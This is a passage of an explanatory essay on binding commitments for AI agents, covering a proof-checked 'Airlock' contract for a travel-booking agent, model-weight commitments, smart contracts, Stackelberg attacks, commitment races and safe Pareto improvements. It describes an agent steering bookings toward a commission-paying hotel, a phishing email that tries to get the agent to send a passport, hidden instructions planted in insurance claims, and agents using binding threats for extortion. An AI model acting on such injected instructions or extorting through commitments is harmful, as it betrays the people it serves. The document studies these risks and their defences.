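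Suppose the agent has booked the first night for 900 euros and wants to spend 600 on the second. The amount in a booking request caps the charge, including fees, so the model allows totals from 900 to 1,500 euros. Simple arithmetic proves that all of these are within the budget. If the agent then requests a 550-euro room for the third night, the total could reach 2,050 euros, which is over the budget. The statement the agent has to prove is now false, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock rejects the call. The agent can look for a 500-euro room instead.

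A fixed limit of 666 euros per night would also protect the budget, but it would have ruled out the first hotel. Under the contract, the agent can divide the money in any way.

The model must also allow at least one state for the requested call. If the model did not cover bookings for a ninth night, for example, the agent could "prove" that all the allowed states were safe, because there would be none to check.

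Finding a proof takes time, and prices or messages may change in the meantime. The agent's request therefore states how many of the Airlock's regular control steps may pass before the call runs, and the proof must cover any changes that could occur during those steps. If the proof arrives too late, the Airlock does not run the call. The control steps also end the contract and refund the escrow as the deadline approaches.

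In a sample session, the agent first tries to book the Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the call because the hotel has no rating. The agent then asks for a rating from the contract's "expert", an AI model whose prompt both sides fixed at signing. The expert gives the Belvedere a 5. The Airlock records this first answer, so asking again doesn't change the rating.

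Later, the agent reads an email, supposedly from the visa office, asking for the passport. It tries to send it, but the address is not the consulate's, so it can't produce a proof and the Airlock rejects the call. This check doesn't depend on detecting the trick or on any information about the commission. When the agent claims its payment too early, the Airlock rejects that call as well. Once the consulate grants the visa, the agent can prove it has finished and collect the 300 euros, and the family can't veto the payment.

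### What the theorems guarantee

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the contract's restrictions hold from its start until it closes, whatever the agent requests. They also prove that the contract can have only one of three outcomes: it never starts, it pays the agency for work that met the stated goal, or it terminates under the agreed conditions. If it has a deadline, payment or termination begins by then.

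These theorems do not guarantee that the agent will arrange the trip. If it does nothing for 30 days, it breaks no restriction, and the family gets its 300 euros back. The Airlock can prevent forbidden actions but can't make the agent do useful ones, so the escrow has to provide the incentive. That part of the contract is an ordinary strategic commitment, and the agency could still abandon the job if another customer offered it more. A bank may also fail to complete a transfer after the Airlock orders it.

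In the dilemma between Alice's and Bob's agents, such a contract could stop an agent from collecting payment for work it had not done, but it could not force the agent to do the work.

### What the proofs take for granted

The guarantees hold even if the agent is dishonest, but they assume that the parts around it work as described. Four of these assumptions are easy to see in the travel contract.

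| Assumption | In the travel contract | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Custody | Only the Airlock can release the passport and the escrow | The family leaves another copy of the passport in a shared folder |
| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock's tools | The agent finds an open network connection and writes to a hotel directly |
| Tool models | A hotel never charges more than the amount in the booking | The records show 1,950 euros, but a hotel adds a fee of 150 |
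| Contract text | The terms cover everything the family wants to protect | The family forgets to require that all three hotels be in the same city |

The proofs also require the checker to accept only true statements and the Airlock to run its program correctly.

The contract text may be the hardest part to get right. Under the terms above, the agent can commit 2,000 euros to hotels before the consulate decides. If the consulate refuses the visa, the family gets back the 300 euros in escrow but may still owe the hotels. The agent can also favour a hotel that pays a commission, as long as the hotel is rated at least 7, or book two hotels for the same night if the budget allows.

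The rating comes from an AI model that looks at photos and reviews. Both sides have agreed to treat that rating as true, so a hotel with enough fake reviews could pass. Better proofs would not fix these problems, because the Airlock would enforce exactly what the family signed.

Ciliberto and colleagues have formalised the framework in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and published the code and proofs. The travel session is an illustration with simplified proof scripts. It does not show how often a real agent would find the proofs it needs, how long finding them would take, or how many families would write a contract that protects them. The paper also covers only one agent under one contract at a time. The framework's mathematics is therefore much better supported than its practical use for booking travel.

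### Proving which model answered

A commitment can also bind a company to a particular AI model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes an insurer that uses a private model to approve or deny claims. The insurer publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, and an auditor tests that model. For each later claim, the insurer supplies a cryptographic proof that the committed model produced the decision, without revealing the weights. This stops the insurer from passing the audit with one model and using another for its customers.

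This fixes which model answers but doesn't show that the model behaves well. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all its promises in one game and broke most of them in another, and a commitment to its weights would have been the same in both. An audit may not show good behavior either, since Luck and colleagues found that a certified model can score over 99 percent on the audit data and under 30 percent on fresh data from the same distribution. They recommend testing models on data that is independent of both the model and its training data.

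The proof also has to cover everything the model reads. If the insurer can add hidden instructions to a customer's claim, the committed model may correctly follow them and deny the claim. Even when the proof shows that the model approved a claim, a person or program still has to pay the customer.

### Decentralized commitment devices

Three years before the travel contract, *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) proposed that AI agents use blockchains and cryptography to make binding agreements. Many cooperation schemes assume a mediator everyone trusts. Sun and colleagues wanted to replace that mediator with smart contracts, which no single operator controls, and to test agents on systems where real money is at stake.

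Two cars at a crossing illustrate why an agent's commitment needs to be binding. A random signal tells each car to go fast, drive cautiously or stop. If one car stops and the other drives cautiously, as told, the cautious car gets a payoff of 6, but it could get 7 by going fast. If it has put down a deposit and would lose more than 1 by disobeying, it does better to obey.

The deposit doesn't stop the signal's operator from cheating. A car that obeys the signals gets about 4.3 on average. If it bribes the operator to let it go fast while the other car stops, it gets 7 every time. A sealed seed combined with a public random value, as in the restaurant inspections, would let both drivers check the draw.

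Sun and colleagues acknowledge limits to their proposal. Whoever decides the order of a blockchain's transactions can profit from seeing them first, as in a sandwich attack. A contract can also execute correctly on false information, for instance if a car's owner alters the car so that it misreads "caution" as "fast".

Proving that an agent ran the promised program also took a lot of computation. In 2023, such proofs were feasible for networks about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and added 10 to 20 times the normal computing time. Most systems in use instead watched for violations and punished them afterwards. This works only if the penalty exceeds what a cheater can gain, and Sun and colleagues cite a case in which a mismatch led to a loss of $20 million.

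A binding agreement can also be very one-sided. Sun and colleagues describe earlier experiments with learning agents in which one agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the benefit of cooperating. The same could happen in the dilemma between Alice's and Bob's agents, where each gets 3 if both work. If Alice's agent could bind itself first, it could refuse to work unless Bob's agent also worked and paid it 2.9. Bob's agent would then get 0.1 if it accepted and nothing if it refused.

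## The ultimatum game with verifiable threats

The ultimatum game is the simplest case in which an agent that binds itself first can take nearly all the gains from a deal. A proposer offers a responder a whole number of units out of 100. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the rest; otherwise, both get nothing. They play once, and each cares only about its own share.

The responder gets 1 by accepting an offer of 1 and nothing by rejecting it, so it accepts. The proposer can predict this, so it offers 1 and keeps 99. The responder could threaten to reject any offer below 99, but the proposer has no reason to believe the threat.

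Now suppose the responder first deploys a smart contract that responds to offers on its behalf and rejects any below 99. The threat is credible because the responder can't cancel the contract and the proposer can read it. The proposer gets 1 by offering 99 and nothing by offering less, so it offers 99 and the responder never has to carry out the threat.

The proposer could instead deploy a contract that can only offer 1. If each agent commits before seeing the other's contract, the responder's contract rejects the offer and both get nothing.

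| | Responder is free to choose | Responder must reject offers below 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer is free to choose | Proposer 99, responder 1 | Proposer 1, responder 99 |
| Proposer must offer 1 | Proposer 99, responder 1 | 0 each |

### A contract as a cut in the game tree

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) gives a general model of such contracts. A game is a tree in which each branching point belongs to a player and each branch is a possible move. A contract is a "cut" that permanently removes some of its owner's branches but leaves at least one move at every point that remains. If a player can't tell two points apart, the contract must make the same cut at both. Choosing a contract becomes the first move in a larger game, which contains a copy of the original game for every possible cut. The players solve the larger game by working backwards from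 its endings.

In the ultimatum game, the responder has 101 branching points, one for each offer from 0 to 100. At each one, the responder's contract can remove "accept", remove "reject" or leave both, so there are 3^101 possible contracts, or about 10^48. The contract above removes "accept" for offers from 0 to 98 and changes nothing else.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach observe that having the first contract is never a disadvantage, because its owner can deploy an empty one. If both players have contracts, the one with the first contract gets 99, because that contract can depend on the second. A responder with the first contract can commit to accept 99 if the proposer's contract is bound to offer 99, and to reject everything otherwise, so the proposer can no longer gain by binding itself to offer 1. A proposer with the first contract can commit to offer 1 to a responder whose contract accepts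 1, and to offer nothing to any other.

Economists call the outcome with one contract a Stackelberg equilibrium, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a dominant firm that commits before its rival chooses. The outcome with two contracts is a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium.

Finding the best contract can be easy or practically impossible, depending on the number of contracts and whether players can see all earlier moves. For games with two contracts and visible moves, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of points in the tree times the number of endings. For the ultimatum game, that product is about 61,000, far less than the number of possible contracts. If players can't see some earlier moves, the problem is NP-complete with three players and a single contract, so a fast general algorithm would also lead to fast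 algorithms for many other problems for which none is known. With an unlimited number of contracts, the problem is at least as hard even when every move is visible. These results are proved, but NP-completeness for three contracts and visible moves is only a conjecture.

These results show that finding the best contract is difficult in the hardest games. That difficulty doesn't protect the proposer in the ultimatum game, because a responder can write "reject anything below 99" without searching for it.

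### Three bidders, two items and three cents

In *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) call a contract that changes a game's equilibrium to its owner's advantage a "Stackelberg attack". One of their examples is an auction of two identical items in which three bidders know each other's valuations and winners pay their own bids.

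Suppose two identical items are being auctioned, and one is worth $10 to Alice, $8 to Bob and $6 to Charlie. Without contracts, Alice and Bob each bid $6.01 and win. Now Alice deploys a contract that bids two cents if the other two have bound themselves to bid one cent, and $6.01 if they haven't. If they comply, Alice gets an item for two cents, and Bob and Charlie have equal chances of getting the other for one cent. Bob's expected gain is about $4, compared with $1.99 in the normal auction, and Charlie's is about $3 instead of nothing. So both comply, and the seller collects three cents instead of $12.02.

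The attack fails if the values are too far apart. If the items were worth $16 to Alice and $14 to Bob, he would gain about $8 in the normal auction and only $7 from the lottery, so he would refuse. Alice might then have to guarantee a bidder like him an item, which she can do in a larger auction.

Charlie could also lead the attack by threatening to bid $8.01, more than an item is worth to him. The attack can leave a buyer worse off, although Landis and Schwartzbach describe it as good for all the buyers. In one of their own cases, where the values are 25, 50 and 75 and the lowest bidder leads, the highest bidder's expected gain falls from 50 to 37.5.

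Sealing the bids doesn't prevent the attack, because the contracts react to each other's code, not to the bids. The model already assumes sealed bids. For large auctions, Landis and Schwartzbach prove that the attack almost always works if bidders' values are uniformly distributed and there are up to 53 percent more bidders than items. The result covers first-price auctions, second-price auctions and Ethereum's transaction fee system. It assumes that bidders can estimate each other's values and deploy contracts that read each other's code, so it shows a theoretical weakness, not how often anyone exploits it.

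Other researchers have found similar attacks in different settings. *Stackelberg Attack on Protocol Fee Governance* (2024) describes how the investors who supply an exchange contract's funds can attack the people who set its fees. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (2024) proves that an attack exists in a game between an impatient buyer and two or more vendors.

Some games resist such attacks. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) defines a game as "Stackelberg resilient" if adding contracts in any order leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. The ultimatum game is not resilient, but any game whose equilibrium is already every player's favourite outcome is. Landis and Schwartzbach also compared two published escrow designs and found that only one was resilient. In the other, a seller could use a contract to force the buyer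 to dispute the delivery of an item that had arrived, and so lose its deposit. They also prove that a game resilient when a given number of players can deploy contracts is resilient when fewer can.

### A threat inside a sealed envelope

A threat works only if the other side sees it before choosing, as in Schelling's payoff table, so a hiding commitment makes a poor threat. Suppose the responder seals the rule "reject anything below 99", which a contract will enforce. Whatever the proposer offers, the responder would do at least as well if it were free to accept, so a threat the proposer can't see can only lose the responder money.

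The proposer might still suspect a threat, with probability p. Offering 1 would then give it an expected 99(1 − p), while offering 99 would give it a certain 1, so it gives in only if p is above 98/99, or about 99 percent. A sealed demand for 50 would be more persuasive. Giving in would leave the proposer with 50, so it would do so if p were above 49/99, just under one half.

Landis and Schwartzbach discuss a real example of a secret threat, the letters in which a British prime minister tells submarine commanders whether to retaliate if a nuclear attack destroys the government. An attacker doesn't know what the letters say, but even a small chance of retaliation may deter it because the loss would be so great. The proposer in the ultimatum game, by contrast, risks only 99 units and would give up 98 of them by complying.

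The responder could disclose only part of its rule early, instead of opening the whole commitment. Suppose its contract accepts less than 99 from certain favoured customers, and it doesn't want to publish their names. A cryptographic proof could show that the sealed rule rejects every offer below 99 from this proposer, without revealing the names.

Such a proof has to cover everything that affects the proposer's choice. If the sealed minimum is 60 and the responder proves only that it is at least 50, the proposer may offer 50, and both get nothing. The proof must also rule out a clause that lets the responder cancel the contract.

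### Bagwell's one percent of noise

A target may also misread a threat or receive a false report of it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise of this kind eliminates the advantage of moving first. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this using a similar game with payoffs in German marks.

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
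|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | Leader 4.80, follower 2.40 | Leader 1.60, follower 0.80 |
| Leader plays C | Leader 6.40, follower 3.20 | Leader 3.20, follower 4.80 |

The follower does best by matching the leader's move. If the follower always sees that move correctly, the leader plays S and gets 4.80, compared with 3.20 from playing C.

Now suppose the follower's information is wrong 1 percent of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader plays S, it dismisses a report of C as an error and plays S anyway. The leader could then switch to C and get 6.40, so S can't be part of an equilibrium in which neither player randomises. In the only equilibrium of that kind, both play C and the leader gets 3.20.

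In the ultimatum game, the argument works only if binding has a cost, because a responder that expects an offer of 99 would accept it anyway and so gains nothing by staying unbound. But if the contract costs a small fee and the proposer is certain enough to ignore any report, the responder can save the fee by not deploying the contract. *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) describes a similar 2004 result by Felix Vardy, in which the leader's advantage disappears in every equilibrium without randomising if the follower has to pay even a tiny amount to see the leader's move. Similarly, a proposer that is already certain what the responder has done won't pay to read its contract.

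Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. With 1 percent noise, the game above has an equilibrium in which the leader plays S 99 percent of the time. The follower plays S always after a report of S and about 49 percent of the time after a report of C. The leader gets 4.78 on average, only about two pfennigs less than with perfect information.

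Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer object that Bagwell's and Vardy's results require the follower to be certain of the leader's move before looking. In practice, a follower usually has some doubt about the leader's preferences or rationality, which gives it a reason to look. In their example, the follower sees the move perfectly with a known probability and otherwise sees nothing. The leader keeps its advantage, without randomising, if that probability is at least three quarters.

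The experiment also supports the critics. Huck and Müller had 20 leaders at each noise level play five rounds, each against a new partner. With 1 percent noise, the number of leaders who played S rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the last. With 10 percent noise, it rose from 7 to 14. Without noise, it was 15 in the first round and 14 in the last, partly because some leaders seemed to get bored. A threat can therefore probably still work if it is occasionally misread, although the players were students playing for small sums and the game involved no threats.

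### Better deals or better extortion

Several researchers expect advanced AI systems to become better than people at binding themselves. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, an analysis for the Center on Long-Term Risk, discusses how this could happen. The argument for this ability is that many conflicts continue because neither side can trust the other to keep an agreement. Leskelä cites a standard theory in international relations that explains wars this way. States also spend resources on arms and monitoring that they could save if promises were reliable.

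The ability to make binding commitments also makes threats more practical. In a game from Landis and Schwartzbach, one player has a coin and the other can trigger nuclear annihilation. The threat is empty without a contract, so the first player keeps the coin. If a contract makes the second player retaliate automatically unless it receives the coin, the first player hands it over.

Leskelä expects AI systems to find cooperative commitments easier to make than threats. Two agents that want a deal will both help verify it, but the target of a threat has no reason to help prove the threat is real. Simple automatic devices are an exception, because others can understand them without much help. The responder's contract in the ultimatum game is one such device, since anyone can read its one-line rule on a public ledger. The need for verification offers little protection against extortion where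 such contracts exist.

For more complex promises, agents would need to understand each other. Leskelä doubts this will be easy for systems built from large neural networks, since researchers still can't fully explain the behaviour of a nematode with 302 neurons. A much more capable arbitrator might check promises for everyone, but it could cost more than the deals are worth. Agents that trust each other because of a shared design or history might also vouch for one another. Leskelä presents these ideas as informed speculation.

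### The race to bind first

If the agent whose contract commits first gets 99 units, each agent has an incentive to bind itself before the other does. An agent that stops to learn about its opponent may find that the opponent has already committed. Researchers call this a commitment race. The danger is that both agents bind themselves to incompatible demands before either can see the conflict.

Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units, and each chooses to be firm or flexible without seeing the other's choice. A firm agent binds itself to demand 70, and a flexible one takes whatever is left. Two flexible agents get 50 each, and two firm agents get nothing. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent is firm with probability 0.4. Both choices then earn 42 on average, which is 0.4 · 30 + 0.6 · 50 for being flexible and 0.6 · 70 for being firm.

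| Firm agent's demand | Chance that each agent is firm | Chance that both get nothing | Average for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 40% | 16% | 42 |
| 99 | 98% | 96% | 2 |

A commitment device that allows more extreme demands leaves both agents much worse off here. In other equilibria, one agent is always firm and the other is always flexible. These equilibria waste nothing, but the agents would have to agree on who gets which role.

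*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes the race more broadly. Before bargaining starts, each agent can bind itself to a rule for making demands, learn what the other has done, or spend time preparing. Bargaining fails if the agents lock in incompatible demands, such as 50 percent and 70 percent. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, since they may have wrong beliefs about each other's commitments. The probabilities in the table could therefore be far too high or too low for real agents. The model is a conceptual framework and contains no theorem or measurement.

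Blockchain research also hasn't settled what happens when every participant can commit. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) covers attackers who commit first and leaves that question open.

### Conditional contracts

One possible remedy is to make each agent's demand depend on the other agent's contract, as in the program equilibrium that solved the dilemma between Alice's and Bob's agents. Here, both agents could deploy a rule that splits the units equally if the other agent's contract contains the same rule, and makes no deal otherwise.

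However, the agents could also deploy matching rules that give the responder 99. The proposer would get 1 by keeping its rule and nothing by changing it, so this is an equilibrium too. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) summarises "folk theorems" for such contracts. They show that, with suitable contracts, an equilibrium can produce any feasible division that gives each player at least what it can guarantee for itself. In the ultimatum game, neither agent can guarantee itself more than zero, so every division is possible. Conditional contracts don't give the agents a reason to choose an equal split over any other division.

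An agent can also use conditional commitments to exploit a weaker opponent. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise she accepts no less than half, and fights if they disagree. If Bob has already bound himself to demand 70 percent, her more flexible rule still leads to a fight.

### Refusing to reward threats

The proposer could adopt a policy of ignoring threats. If the responder knows this before it binds itself, threatening gains it nothing.

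The proposer can deter a threat even if the responder isn't certain that the proposer will refuse. Suppose the proposer normally offers 50 and would ignore a threat with probability r. A responder that binds itself to demand 99 gets 99(1 − r) on average, compared with 50 if it makes no threat. It does better without the threat if r is above 49/99, just under one half. But if the proposer normally offers only 1, r has to be above 98/99. A proposer that makes generous offers can therefore deter threats even if it ignores them much less reliably.

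The order of commitment still matters, because a proposer that refuses to give in gets nothing if the responder has already bound itself. The responder's contract can even reject every offer from a proposer that has adopted this policy. Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate this with a prime minister who learns that an enemy has ordered its submarines to attack if Britain's letters call for retaliation.

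DiGiovanni suggests that an agent could avoid learning about the other's commitments until it is ready to make its own. An early demand then can't influence it, so the other agent has less reason to make one. But the other agent may do the same, and each may end up making its demand without having seen the other's.

The agents also have to agree on what counts as a threat. A responder that rejects anything below 50 may see this as insisting on a fair share, while a proposer that expected to keep 99 may see it as extortion. The argument for refusing threats is plausible if both sides share a standard of fairness, but the calculation above does not provide one.

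### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that can't agree on who should win may still be able to make losing less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that, however the players would have played the original, leaves none of them worse off and in at least one case makes someone better off. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives the example of two countries disputing a newly navigable seaway, where each can send its navy or just announce a claim.

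| | B announces | B sends its navy |
|---|---|---|
| A announces | 2 each | A 0, B 5 |
| A sends its navy | A 5, B 0 | −10 each |

If each country expects to get 5, no fixed agreement will satisfy both, because the best available outcomes are worth only 7 in total. They can instead agree to play a "token game". Each writes down "navy" or "announce", and they reveal their choices at the same time. They then run the lottery they agreed on for that pair of choices. The lotteries turn a payoff of v in the original table into 0.6v + 2.

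| | B writes "announce" | B writes "navy" |
|---|---|---|
| A writes "announce" | 3.2 each | A 2, B 5 |
| A writes "navy" | A 5, B 2 | −4 each |

No payoff is lower than before. Because every payoff changes by the same formula, the countries' incentives have the same structure, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that they would make the same choices. (Their own table gives −5.5 each when both write "navy", which doesn't fit the formula. An even chance of joint control, worth 2 each, or war, worth −10 each, gives the required −4.)

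Some of the lotteries use moves the countries would normally avoid. If A writes "navy" and B writes "announce", both claim the whole seaway, and a random draw decides which one uses its navy. The country that uses its navy gets 8 and the other gets −1. A has a two-thirds chance of being chosen, so A averages 5 and B averages 2. The countries can make the draw checkable with public random numbers or with a cryptographic coin flip, which uses a commitment scheme.

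The method doesn't work for the two agents dividing 100 units. Unless both are firm, they already share all 100, so neither can gain without the other losing. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) offer a workaround that involves selling a bet to an outsider.

In the version with demands of 70, the agents agree to share the 100 units whatever happens, and use payments to reproduce the original payoffs. If both write "firm", the 100 units go to an outsider who bought a bet on that outcome, and the agents still get none of them. An outsider who thinks this has a 16 percent chance should be willing to pay up to 16 units for the bet. If the agents split that price equally, each gains 8 units in every case, and their average payoff rises from 42 to 50. With demands of 99, the bet is worth about 96 units, and the average rises from about 2 to 50.

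Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that such a bet can raise the expected total to the game's maximum if the outsider pays its full expected value. The agents must not make other commitments before selling the bet, since they could raise its price by making conflict more likely. The outsider must not be able to influence the agents' choices, because it profits when they fail to agree. The price must also stay secret until the agents have chosen, or it might change their beliefs about each other.

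Sauerberg and Oesterheld also simulated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine moves per player. Token games with payments offered improvements substantially more often than earlier methods. The simulations did not test whether anyone would accept an improvement or play the new game like the old one. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé study AI systems that can base their decisions on each other's programs.

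The agents must also choose among the available improvements, and the simulations suggest that allowing payments tends to make this harder. The two agents above could split the 16 units equally, or one could take 15. An agent that can bind itself first could refuse to sell the bet unless it gets 15, which would turn the sale into another ultimatum game.
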